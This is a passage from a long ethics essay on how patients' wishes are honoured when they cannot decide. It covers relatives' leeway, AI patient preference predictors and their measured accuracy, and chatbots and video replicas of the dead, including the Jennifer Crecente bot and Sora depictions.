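A patient can settle part of this dispute herself by deciding how strictly others should follow her instructions. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's, and how much leeway doctors and relatives should have to override that answer in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine per cent would allow no leeway, 19 per cent a little, 11 per cent a lot and 31 per cent complete leeway.

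Christina Puchalski and colleagues found even more willingness to hand over the decision in *Patients Who Want Their Family and Physician to Make Resuscitation Decisions for Them* (2000). Among 513 older hospital patients, 71 per cent preferred to let their family and doctor decide about resuscitation rather than have their own stated preference followed, as did 78 per cent of 646 seriously ill patients. Patients seem to want their family involved more than their doctor. In *Dialysis patients' preferences for family-based advance care planning* (1999), 91 per cent of patients wanted to include relatives in future discussions, while 36 per cent wanted to include doctors. The patients were also most comfortable with laws that let the family decide.

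The wish to delegate is more common in some populations than in others. The review *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* reports it among over half of patients, especially in Asian populations. In the United States, it is particularly strong among African Americans, according to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*.

But when researchers ask patients to choose between getting the treatment they would want and sparing their relatives stress, most choose the treatment. These findings are compatible if patients expect their relatives to choose well. A patient who cares about the result may still want her daughter to decide, because she trusts her to get it right.

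The evidence on leeway changes how to interpret a surrogate's error rate. If a woman gives her daughter complete leeway, she has used what Enoch calls sovereignty to let her daughter make the final decision. Her daughter may then choose something the woman would not have chosen, which a study would count as a wrong prediction even though it wouldn't go against the woman's wishes. For a patient who wanted no leeway, the same choice would override a decision she had made. Doctors can't tell how much leeway a patient wants from her views on ventilators and feeding tubes, so a directive form needs a separate question about it.

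## AI that predicts what a patient would have chosen

*Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* (2024), an editorial by Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues, describes a woman in intensive care who has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and can't breathe on her own. After nearly a week on a ventilator, her kidneys are failing too. Her children must decide whether she should have dialysis, and they may soon have to decide about a feeding tube. They try to remember any conversation that would tell them what she would want. The editorial discusses software that might help them, called a preference predictor, which estimates which treatment a patient like her would choose. Its supporters point out that relatives, who make this prediction now, are wrong about a third of the time.

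Hospitals don't yet use preference predictors. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that none had entered real clinical use in the eighteen years since they were first proposed. Researchers told Belanger the same thing for *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* (2025). The evidence so far comes from surveys, simulated patients and small workshops.

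### How the two designs work

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out the first design in detail in 2014. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, general values and experience of illness, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics go with which choices. When a patient lost the ability to decide, doctors would enter her characteristics, and the model would estimate the probability that she would want a particular treatment. If about 80 per cent of similar respondents had refused long-term ventilation, it would estimate her chance of refusing at about 80 per cent.

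Rid and Wendler described three ways to use the estimate. It could simply inform the discussion between doctors and relatives. It could be a weak default, which doctors follow unless a relative objects, or a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. A later proposal would give an algorithm the authority to decide for patients who have no legally authorized surrogate.

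*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed the second design, called the P4. It starts with a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers would then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on the patient's emails, blog posts, social media activity and medical records. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) explains that this changes how likely the model is to produce particular words, so its output moves closer to the patient's vocabulary, favourite phrases and common views. A doctor could then describe the medical situation and ask the model what the patient would choose.

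While they are well, patients could improve the training data by using routine appointments to answer questions about hypothetical treatments. They could also decide which sources should count most. A woman who jokes on social media but writes serious letters to her sister might want the developers to use only the letters.

### What the tests found

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, NEJM AI, 2025) reports the first test of a machine-learning predictor. The models used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether each person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, such as age and sex. A second used information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records, and a third added more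 about the person's own preferences.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained each model on four of them and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had been used for testing. No model was therefore tested on answers it had been trained on. The highest average accuracy was 70.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

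*When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the medical podcast Code & Cure, reports that the partners were right only about 58 per cent of the time. Many of them answered "I don't know". If the researchers counted those answers as mistakes, the comparison understates how well partners would do in a hospital, where they would have to choose. The hosts were surprised that basic facts such as age and sex predicted people's answers better than their stated values did. That finding counts against the personalised design, which depends on the idea that knowing a patient's values will greatly improve predictions.

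Nobody has yet tested the P4 as its inventors describe it, with a model fine-tuned on years of a real patient's writings. Researchers have instead given language models a direct description of a patient's values or a sample of her past choices. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues wrote scenarios about 50 simulated patients who needed an urgent decision and could not make it themselves. They gave each patient five profiles of values, in formats ranging from numerical rankings to short narratives. The models had to identify the treatment under consideration and then recommend what to do. They identified the treatment correctly in 44 of the 50 scenarios.

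Three experts rated the recommendations out of 5, giving them an average of 3.92 for being medically reasonable and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's values. The lower score is notable because the models only had to apply the values, not discover them. But it can't be converted into a percentage of correct predictions, because there were no real patients to make a choice.

*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4's predictions against the known answers of 50 synthetic patients, who were generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of surviving long-term, limits on health, and cost. When GPT-4 saw 28 of a patient's choices, it predicted the other 20 with an accuracy of about 70 per cent. Its accuracy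 was 64 per cent with ten sample choices and 53 per cent, barely better than chance, with five. It did better when the two treatments were very different, but families are least likely to need help in those cases.

A language model may fail to learn a person's views from a few examples even when the examples contain the necessary information. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could learn a person's moral views about allocating kidneys from 20 of that person's choices. Showing the models these choices produced little or no systematic improvement. A simple neural network trained on the same choices reached 82 per cent accuracy in one version of the task and 76 per cent in another, so the choices did contain usable information.

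The most impressive figure comes from the smallest study, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 people in Singapore trained an AI agent, built on GPT-4o, to make decisions about CPR for them. The participants entered their preferences and then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to a terminal illness with weeks to live. They agreed with the agent 86.7 per cent of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* cites this result for a prototype that the university is now extending.

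But these participants had told the agent what they cared about shortly before it decided, and they could correct it. An incapacitated patient may have written nothing relevant for ten years. Many people would want CPR during a treatable infection and refuse it in the last weeks of a terminal illness, so a fixed rule that ignored the individual might also have scored well. Six of the 15 participants couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them, so their realistic alternative to the agent was a stranger.

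GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones may well make better use of the same evidence. To find out, researchers need to check whether a patient's values change the advice. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) has a suitable design. It adds different statements of values to the same medical case and compares how aggressive a treatment each of four newer models recommends. It also records whether each model reports that the values influenced its recommendation, so researchers can identify a model that mentions a patient's wishes but gives everyone the same advice.

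### What 70.6 per cent accuracy means

Over 1,000 decisions, a predictor with 70.6 per cent accuracy would be right about 706 times and wrong about 294 times. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023) reports that 65.2 per cent of respondents in the same Swiss survey said they would want CPR. If the share was similar among the people in the NEJM AI study, somebody who knew nothing about them could have been right about 652 times by always guessing yes, and the predictor should be judged against that baseline.

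| Who or what predicts the answer | Right in 1,000 | Wrong in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The person's partner | about 580 | about 420 |
| A guess of "yes" for everyone | about 652 | about 348 |
| The most accurate model | about 706 | about 294 |

Guessing yes for everyone would also have been more accurate than the partners were, so the models' advantage over partners is less impressive than it first appears. The best model made 54 fewer mistakes than that guess would have, or about a sixth fewer.

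Even this may not be an improvement for patients, because the mistakes are of different kinds. If doctors try to resuscitate everyone, all 348 mistakes are attempts on people who didn't want them. The model's 294 mistakes will include some patients who wanted CPR but were predicted to refuse it. Suppose there are 100 of them. Using the model then spares 154 people an unwanted attempt but denies 100 people one they wanted. Trying to resuscitate everyone is better if withholding CPR from someone who wants it is more than 1.54 times as bad as attempting it on someone who doesn't. Many people would think it is, although the loss is smaller for a patient whom CPR would almost certainly not have saved.

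Average accuracy also doesn't show how reliable a prediction is for each patient. Suppose one predictor gives each of 1,000 patients a 70 per cent chance of wanting CPR. A second predictor's answer has a 95 per cent chance of being right for 400 of them and only a 54 per cent chance for the other 600. If those figures are correct, the first will be right about 700 times and the second about 704 times (380 in the first group and 324 in the second). The second is much more useful, because doctors could give its predictions a lot of weight for the 400 patients and, for the other 600, spend their time looking for a letter or a friend.

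This works only if the probabilities are calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if, among patients it gives a 90 per cent chance of refusing, about 90 per cent would refuse. In the first section's formula, a wrong probability can lead to the wrong decision even when the threshold is right. Suppose a hospital withholds CPR only from patients who are at least 90 per cent likely to refuse it. If the software reports 95 per cent for a group in which only 70 per cent would refuse, then of every hundred patients in the group, doctors will withhold CPR from 30 who would have accepted it, when they expected five.

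Researchers can check whether a predictor's confidence is justified by comparing it with how often the predictor is right. *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the choices of 605 synthetic kidney transplant patients from one, three or five of their other choices, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100 each time. A calibrated model would be right in about 80 per cent of the cases where its confidence was 80. Researchers also have to check smaller groups, because a predictor can be calibrated across a whole country but badly overconfident about recent immigrants.

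Another problem is that only 9.3 per cent of the Swiss respondents knew roughly how likely a 70-year-old is to leave hospital alive after CPR outside hospital, and those who overestimated the chances were more likely to want it. A model trained on these answers learns to predict what people say when misinformed, and a more accurate model would reproduce their misunderstanding more closely. Informed consent requires the answer a patient would give after a doctor had explained the odds, which may be different.

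Critics also argue that a predictor must clearly outperform relatives to be worth its cost. Earp and colleagues, replying in 2026 to all the published objections they knew of, concede that the case for the P4 is strongest if it does. But they think a predictor only as accurate as relatives could still be faster, use more recent information than an old directive, and help patients who have no relatives. They disclose that one of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

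### Whether a statistical guess respects the patient

The best-known objection to Rid and Wendler's design is that it uses the wrong kind of evidence. Suppose a woman is in intensive care, and most women of her age, religion and education would refuse dialysis. Doctors who stop treatment for that reason may be doing what she would have wanted, but they haven't based the decision on her own values. Critics say that respecting her autonomy means deciding for reasons she would recognize as hers.

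David Enoch's account of hypothetical consent doesn't require a doctor to know the patient's reasons, which suggests that statistics about other people can be legitimate evidence that she would agree, though rarely strong evidence. But statistics can't show how deep her commitment is, which Enoch thinks determines how bad it is to override her.

Earp and colleagues make a similar point about a grandfather who would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of a full mental recovery. It helps his family to know this even if nobody understands why he feels that way. But they also designed the P4 to meet the objection, by basing its predictions on things the patient wrote or did. It could even present evidence. In their example, it predicts that a patient would not want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate, and cites a 1990 email in which he said so after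 a friend's father had a stroke.

Marchegiani thinks this kind of example shows why the P4 is unnecessary. If John's email exists, his family should read it. They can see the date, ask whether he was upset when he wrote it, and consider whether he changed his mind. Fine-tuning strips out those details and treats a joke, an angry remark and a considered opinion as the same kind of text. If no such email exists, the P4 will still produce an answer, probably in something like John's style, but based on patterns in the general text used to train the original model. In that case the P4 is a population-based predictor too, and a more misleading one, because its answers seem to be based on knowledge of John.

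She instead proposes a search tool she calls the Patient Preference Retriever. It would search a patient's digital records for statements relevant to the decision and quote them with their date, source and context. It would sort them into statements for and against the treatment, and leave relatives and doctors to weigh them.

Her argument is strong when a patient made a clear statement, but it divides the cases too neatly. A man may never have mentioned feeding tubes and still have left hundreds of small signs in his messages that he hated depending on other people. No single message would settle the question, but a model might combine them better than a tired daughter reading quotations. Whether it can is an empirical question. Earp and colleagues cite simulations of living people's attitudes as encouraging evidence, but Marchegiani notes that those simulations worked directly from each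 person's interview transcript, which is much easier than recovering scattered clues through fine-tuning.

The search tool can also mislead, because it has to select a few passages from thousands. A family that sees six remarks against ventilation and one in favour may not realize that the tool missed others. Still, relatives can question a quotation in a way they can't question a change in a model's probabilities.

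The bioethicist Ben Schwan raised a separate question, whether a predictor should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues choose the second. They would not want a P4 to reject an intravenous drug just because a patient's terror of needles would have made her refuse it, and they cite Enoch's example of an anxious patient who refuses blood for the same reason. But existing tests count a prediction as correct when it matches the person's stated choice, so a prediction that rightly discounted a phobia would be scored as wrong. If the P4 is meant to identify a patient's deeper values, nobody has yet measured how well it would do that.

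### Predictions that nobody can confirm

Critics object that doctors can't check a prediction with a patient who never recovers. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives' predictions have the same problem. They propose to put hypothetical cases to people who can still decide, and compare how well relatives, the P4 and other methods predict their answers. Where possible, researchers would also study patients close to losing capacity. They could compare predictions made from earlier data with what the patients say just before losing capacity and, if they recover, afterwards.

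This is a fair way to compare methods, but the review *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* warns that illness can change preferences radically, and that survivors answer with hindsight. People who are alive because of a treatment seldom regret it, and those who died can't be asked. A predictor that always recommended treatment might therefore seem accurate when checked against interviews with survivors.

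Changes in people's preferences also limit how accurate any predictor can be. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences in unpredictable ways. If a woman would have refused treatment in March but accepted it in June, a model that learned from her March emails can correctly infer her earlier preference and still get her June choice wrong, even with more data from March. Relatives have the same difficulty, though they may have seen her in June.

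### Using private records without permission

Personalising a prediction requires someone to hand over the patient's messages. Earp and colleagues say that patients should ideally give permission while they are well and choose which sources developers may use. If a patient never gave permission, a surrogate could consent for her, or the developers could use only what she had made public. They add that a hospital could run an open model on its own computers, so no data would leave the building.

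Running the model locally keeps a patient's emails from outside companies but not from her family and doctors, who may be the last people she wanted to read them. Surrogate consent raises the original problem again, because a daughter who releases her mother's messages to help predict her choices is already presuming that her mother would agree to the release. The mother might be glad for her doctors to know that she dreaded dependence, but horrified that they learned it from letters to a former lover.

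The arrangement also weakens one of the best arguments for the P4. Earp and colleagues stress that the P4 could help patients who have no relatives, but those patients also have nobody to give permission for the use of their data. Without advance permission, the software would have to rely on public posts. Several critics think these are poor evidence of what a person wants, because people use them to present themselves as they want to be seen. Earp and colleagues reply that some people are more candid online than face to face, and that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss treatment with a doctor. Both replies are plausible, but neither helps a hospital tell whether a particular patient's posts were sincere.

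### When one model makes the same mistake many times

When families misjudge what a patient would have chosen, they mostly do so for different reasons. One daughter misremembers a conversation, while another can't bear to let her father go. But if a thousand patients depend on the same model, a single flaw in it can affect all of them.

The average number of mistakes may be no higher, but the range of possible outcomes is much wider. Let n be the number of decisions, q the chance that each is wrong, and ρ the correlation between any two mistakes, which is zero if they are independent. The standard deviation of the total number of mistakes is:

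√(n × q × (1 − q) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

Over 1,000 decisions with an error rate of 29.4 per cent, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes is about 14 if the mistakes are independent. A hospital could then expect between roughly 265 and 323 mistakes. If the correlation between mistakes is only 0.05, the standard deviation rises to about 103, and the plausible range runs from about 90 mistakes to 500. A hospital that adopts the model can't tell from the model's average accuracy elsewhere whether its own total will be near the low end of that range.

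The model's mistakes may also keep affecting the same kind of patient. A survey of 1,811 people in Switzerland probably includes very few Jehovah's Witnesses. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients belong to a small religious group whose members nearly all refuse a treatment that most people accept. Their families usually know this and are wrong about perhaps five of the 50. A model that hasn't learned about the group is wrong about nearly all of them, at every hospital that uses it, and could still be more accurate than families overall.

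Running the same model several times is not like consulting several relatives. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found that the variation in one model's answers did not resemble the variety of views among people. If a model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, the consistency may reflect only a bias common to all the runs.

Fine-tuning could reduce the problem by making each patient's model different, but every model would start from the same original. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later worked on the Swiss predictor, worried that a P4 would default to the most common view in its original training data even when the patient held the opposite one. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can adjust how strongly the patient's own data affect the model, and that only testing will show how well this works. A fair test would concentrate on people whose views differ from the majority's, since a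 model that used no personal data would still do well on everyone else.

When an AI system makes the same mistake about many patients, developers can correct it for everybody at once, unlike the separate mistakes of a thousand families. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and the patients it affects are unconscious or dead. Relatives who object that "she was never like that" may be the only warning a hospital gets, so correcting the mistake depends on whether they feel free to speak up.

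### When relatives defer to the prediction

Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that a distressed family will find it hard to resist a direct answer with a number attached. Vasiliki Rahimzadeh, a bioethicist, adds that relatives who disagree with the prediction may feel they have to prove their case. A son who says "I think Mum would want to keep going" sounds less authoritative than software that gives an 82 per cent chance that she would not, even if he is right.

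Earp and colleagues reply that families should be free to ignore the P4, unless the patient is known to have wanted it used, and should get counselling on what its output means. Doctors and relatives would remain responsible for the decision. Earp and colleagues also argue that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflict with the prediction might be useful. A husband who has to explain why he disagrees may realize that he is asking for more treatment because he isn't ready to lose his wife.

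One reviewer of their article compared the P4 to Pandora's box. Once hospitals have the tool, relatives may feel obliged to use it even if it is officially optional, especially when staff are upset that a family seems to be going against the patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues acknowledge the risk and recommend starting with small, controlled trials that measure how much pressure families feel.

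This reply is also in some tension with their claim that the P4 could relieve relatives' stress. The more a daughter relies on the prediction, the less alone she feels with the decision. If she treats it as just one more thing to consider, it may not comfort her much. In *Personalized patient preference predictors, being-towards-death and human autonomy*, Daus (2025) goes further and argues that relatives and patients lose something when they hand over the work of thinking about death, even if the prediction is accurate.

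A relative's deference to the software matters most when the patient trusted relatives to choose. Many of the dialysis patients and hospital patients in the previous section wanted their family to have the final say, even over their own stated preferences. If such a patient's daughter defers to the software, she may follow its prediction of her mother's choice about dialysis but go against her mother's decision about who should choose. A predictor would need to estimate both which treatment a patient would choose and who she would want to decide, and the tests so far have covered only treatment.

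### Helping people write directives instead

Funer and Hempeler think that much of this effort would be better spent on helping people to say what they want while they can. They put a patient's expressed wishes above any prediction because a directive is better evidence, since it records a preference the patient actually formed, and because it is also a decision. They quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". On this view, even a perfect prediction of what a patient would have decided is not a decision she made. Enoch's idea of sovereignty supports the same conclusion.

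They would use AI to make planning easier, for example through decision aids and systems that help people record and update their wishes. The potential benefit is large, because a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to make important decisions when doctors need them to.

Earp and colleagues answer that health services have promoted directives for decades with little success. They cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning changes decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. This is a serious problem for Funer and Hempeler, but also a problem for the P4. If doctors and families often fail to act on what a patient wrote, they may not act on what software predicts she would have written. Ferrario and colleagues similarly argue that preference predictors have failed because they resemble advance directives. Both offer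 a few general preferences, but doctors treating a severe brain injury need help with particular decisions as the patient's condition changes over hours and days.

The two approaches can be combined. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested that a P4 could draft a directive for a person to correct and approve while she is still well. Her approval would turn a prediction into express consent, and she is the one person who knows whether the prediction is right. But people might sign whatever the draft contains. In Johnson and Goldstein's organ donation experiment, changing the default nearly doubled the share of people who agreed to donate. A draft that began with "no CPR" might have a similar effect, so the software should probably ask about the most important treatments before it suggests any answers.

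### Using predictions to judge best interests

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, suggest that predictors could help doctors judge a patient's best interests when nobody knows what she would have chosen. Even if the critics are right about group statistics, using them is less objectionable here, because nobody claims the decision is the patient's own. Weissglass and colleagues argue that predictions could make these decisions faster, more accurate and more consistent, and that such decisions are common enough in intensive care for the improvement to matter. Developers could also use this less controversial setting to find out how well the technology works.

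The proposal suits a patient who arrives alone and unidentified. Doctors already have to guess what someone in her position would want, and a good survey may be a better guide than the opinion of the doctor on duty. The proposal would also fit the English best-interests test, since a judge could give a weak prediction a little weight and set it aside if a friend offered better evidence.

However, consistency can also hide errors. Two doctors who disagree about similar patients can't both be right, but their disagreement shows that the question is open. If both follow the same software, they will agree even when it is wrong. Doctors would use it this way for patients who have no relative at the bedside to say that the prediction doesn't sound like the patient.

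## Chatbots and replicas of the dead

A language model trained on a patient's emails might help doctors guess whether she would refuse dialysis. After her death, it could also exchange messages with her daughter, using the mother's nicknames and favourite jokes. It would then be a griefbot, a chatbot or avatar that uses a dead person's data to speak as that person. Unlike a preference predictor, which estimates the patient's answer to one medical question, a griefbot will answer almost anything in her name, and she can't correct it.

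### Making a griefbot

*The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) lists text messages, emails, social media posts, photos, videos and voice recordings as the usual raw material. Developers can fine-tune a language model on the messages, as the inventors of the P4 propose to do for patients. Or they can leave the model unchanged and start each conversation with hidden instructions that describe the person and include samples of their writing. This is easier and needs very little material. Other programs clone the person's voice or animate a photograph.

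Some products are very simple. Harbinja, Edwards and McVey (2023), in *Governing ghostbots*, describe Deep Nostalgia, which the genealogy company MyHeritage launched in 2021. It applies a fixed sequence of movements to an old photograph, so that a dead relative appears to smile and blink. According to the company, users made 78 million animations. By 2024 a mourner in China could upload a photo and get a talking avatar for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars, while a custom video avatar could cost thousands of dollars.

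Mourners made some of the best-known griefbots after the person had died. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. Joshua Barbeau used Project December, a website where people can create a chatbot of anyone, to talk to a simulation of his fiancée eight years after she died. In 2021 OpenAI temporarily cut off the site's access to its GPT-3 model because it worried about bots that imitated real people without their explicit consent.

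Other people set up a griefbot while they are alive. The journalist James Vlahos recorded his terminally ill father's stories for a "Dadbot", which he later developed into HereAfter AI, a service that lets relatives talk with an audio version of someone who recorded their memories. StoryFile plays back video answers from recorded interviews. These people gave express consent, though what it covers depends on the product. A woman who records answers for StoryFile knows every sentence her grandchildren will hear, but if she agrees to a bot that composes new replies, she can't know what it will say about her marriage or the next election.

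Recordings can also outlast the product a person made them for. If a man recorded his life story in 2020 for playback, that does not mean he agreed to a bot that uses it to give his grandson career advice in 2035. Spitale and Germani make a similar point about a diary. Its author may be happy for her family to read it after her death, but not for software to use it to write new statements in her name.

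### The Jennifer Crecente chatbot

In February 2006 an 18-year-old in Austin, Texas, murdered his ex-girlfriend, Jennifer Crecente, a high school senior. On 2 October 2024 a Google alert led her father, Drew, to a chatbot with her full name and yearbook photo, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024). A stranger had created it on Character.AI, a website where users could make and share chatbots by uploading pictures, voice recordings and short prompts. The profile described her as a video game journalist. Her father thought an AI-generated biography might have confused her with her uncle Brian, who founded the gaming site Kotaku.

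Loh reports in *A girl murdered in 2006 was just revived as an AI chatbot* that the bot had already taken part in at least 69 chats. Drew Crecente asked Character.AI to delete it, keep the records of who had made it, and stop anyone from making another. He received an automated reply with a case number. Brian complained to his almost 31,000 followers on X, and an hour and a half later the company replied there that it had removed the bot for breaking its impersonation rules. Drew said that families without a journalist to speak up for them had no recourse.

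Nobody seems to have asked what Jennifer would have wanted. She died many years before anyone could make such a bot, so the lack of an objection from her is no evidence that she would have consented. The bot also used almost none of her data. It was a general-purpose chatbot with her name, her photo and somebody else's career, so a law that protected her private messages would not have prevented it.

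Vincent Conitzer, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, told Loh that the bot was not quite impersonation, because the website made clear it was an AI, but it was not parody either. The label kept users from believing they were talking to a real teenager, but it did not address the father's complaint that a company might be making money from his murdered daughter's name and face.

### Sora and the famous dead

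OpenAI released Sora 2, a program that generated realistic ten-second videos, on 30 September 2025. Its app was opt-in for the living, who could record their own face and voice and choose who could use them, and OpenAI said it would block other depictions of public figures (OpenAI, *Launching Sora responsibly*, 2025). In practice, this did not protect the dead, whom the company treated as historical figures. Fortune (2025) describes videos in which the rapper Tupac Shakur is alive in Cuba and the wildlife presenter Steve Irwin stabs the stingray that killed him. Others showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store.

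The rule changed over the next two and a half weeks. Within days of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that rights holders would be able to opt in to depictions instead of being included by default. But as of 8 October, the company still left it to the families of the dead to object. Representatives of "recently deceased" public figures could ask OpenAI to stop using the figures' likenesses, but the company did not explain what counted as recent, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025).

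On 16 October, after King's estate complained, OpenAI announced that it was blocking videos of him. It said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but accepted that estates should have ultimate control over their likenesses, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). OpenAI had not asked King's estate for permission before allowing the videos.

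Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop making videos of her father, both for her own sake and because "it's NOT what he'd want". Her father's estate plan supports the second claim, because in it he restricted the use of his likeness for 25 years after his death. Most families have no similar evidence, which makes it hard to separate a relative's knowledge of the dead person's wishes from the relative's own distress at seeing the videos.

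OpenAI's free speech argument has some merit. Playwrights and film-makers have long portrayed dead people without their consent, and an estate with a complete veto could block fair criticism as well as cruel portrayals. But an actor who plays King is visibly someone else, while a realistic video of King robbing a shop looks like footage of something he did. Sora's videos carried watermarks, which might reduce deception, but King's family also objected to the degrading content.

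In March 2026 OpenAI began letting users make videos from photos of their family and friends if they attested that the people in the photos had consented. OpenAI's rules, in *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), did not cover photos of the dead separately. A user could not honestly attest to consent for a photo of his late grandmother unless she had agreed before she died. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video app, on 26 April. According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up scarce computing power.

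### What people say about their own re-creation

In August 2023, 222 American adults took part in a survey experiment about Catherine, an imaginary woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends see an advertisement for a service that would use her texts, audio and video to bring her back as a "virtual android" with her appearance and way of thinking. They don't know what she thought about such services.

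The participants rated how socially acceptable it would be for the friends to go ahead, first with no further information and then assuming that Catherine's parents agreed. They also said whether they would agree if they were Catherine, and if they were her parents. Finally, about half, chosen at random, learned that Catherine had agreed to digital re-creation while she was alive, and the others learned that she had refused. Both groups then rated the friends' plan again.

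| Question | Yes | Neutral | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable if nobody knows what Catherine wanted? | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| Acceptable if her parents agree? | 27% | 16% | 57% |
| Acceptable if she had agreed? | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| Acceptable if she had refused? | 3% | 8% | 89% |
| Would you agree if you were Catherine? | 28% | 14% | 59% |
| Would you agree if you were her parent? | 17% | 17% | 66% |

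Catherine's own consent made far more difference than her parents' permission. A quarter of the participants who learned that she had agreed still found the plan unacceptable, so they must have had some other objection. Of the 108 participants who learned that she had refused, only three found the plan acceptable.

The answers people gave for themselves count against presuming consent. Excluding those who were neutral, about 32 per cent would have agreed to a replica. By the formula in the first section, presuming consent would then make sense only if replicating someone who would have refused were less than half as bad as not replicating someone who would have agreed. That seems unlikely, because few people can be harmed much by the absence of a griefbot they would have accepted.

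The experiment had no comparison group that learned nothing new about Catherine, and participants had already rated the same plan twice, so they could probably tell that her wishes were the point of the last question. They also considered only one story, in which friends want an android. A man who would hate his friends having an android of him might not mind his widow texting privately with a bot. As with posthumous conception, people's answers may depend on who is asking.

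The participants were less willing to agree to a replica when answering as Catherine's parents than when answering as Catherine. Relatives might therefore refuse a replica that the dead person would have accepted, as families sometimes do with organ donation. But this is weak evidence about parents who ask a company for a replica, because they have already decided they want one.

### Comfort for the bereaved

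Barbeau's fiancée never agreed to be simulated, but according to Spitale and Germani, talking to the simulation comforted him and gave him a sense of farewell. Other early users have said that a griefbot helped with loneliness or guilt. A Chinese engineer said he had helped more than 600 families "achieve reunion" with their dead around the annual Tomb-Sweeping Festival. Kuyda has argued that her bot of Mazurenko was a way to accept his death, not to pretend that he was alive.

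People already keep up relationships with the dead without asking permission. Spitale and Germani cite research in which nearly 96 per cent of people did so, through means such as dreams or talking at a grave. A widow who rereads her husband's letters and imagines his reply doesn't need his consent. Defenders of chatbots of the dead may ask why she would need it to get the reply from a bot instead. One reason is that she usually has to give his private messages to a company. Another is that the bot's replies exist outside her head, so she can forward them to his brother or mistake them for something he actually said.

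A private griefbot is also easier to undo than most of the acts in earlier sections. A widow can delete a chatbot of her husband, but nobody can reverse a kidney transplant or a birth. As long as no copies survive, a mistake about his wishes is therefore less serious, which makes A smaller in the formula.

The formula also shows how much comfort would be needed to justify ignoring the survey's majority. Suppose the two mistakes are equally bad, each with a cost of 1, and the chance that the dead person would agree is 0.32. If the bereaved person gets a benefit B whatever the dead person would have said, acting has the lower expected cost when:

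(1 − B) / 2 < 0.32

This holds when B is more than 0.36, meaning the widow's comfort must be worth a little over a third of the wrong done by creating the bot against her husband's wishes. That isn't an absurd requirement, so the argument for griefbots without consent depends heavily on whether they help the bereaved.

The evidence is weak because it comes mostly from people who chose to use a griefbot, and those who found it upsetting may have stopped without saying so. The figure of 96 per cent shows that continuing bonds are normal, but not that a machine that replies has the same effect as a visit to a grave. Critics worry that some users will become dependent and mourn for longer, and that a young child who talks to a dead mother's avatar may not understand that she has died. Spitale and Germani report that the philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann has proposed treating griefbots as experimental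 therapeutic devices, whose makers would have to prove them safe and effective before widespread use.

Such trials would also bear on consent. Many people who don't want a replica of themselves would probably agree to one if it would comfort their wife or husband. But their agreement would depend on that benefit, so if the bot keeps a widow from recovering, it is also wrong to presume that her husband would have consented.

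### Data protection after death

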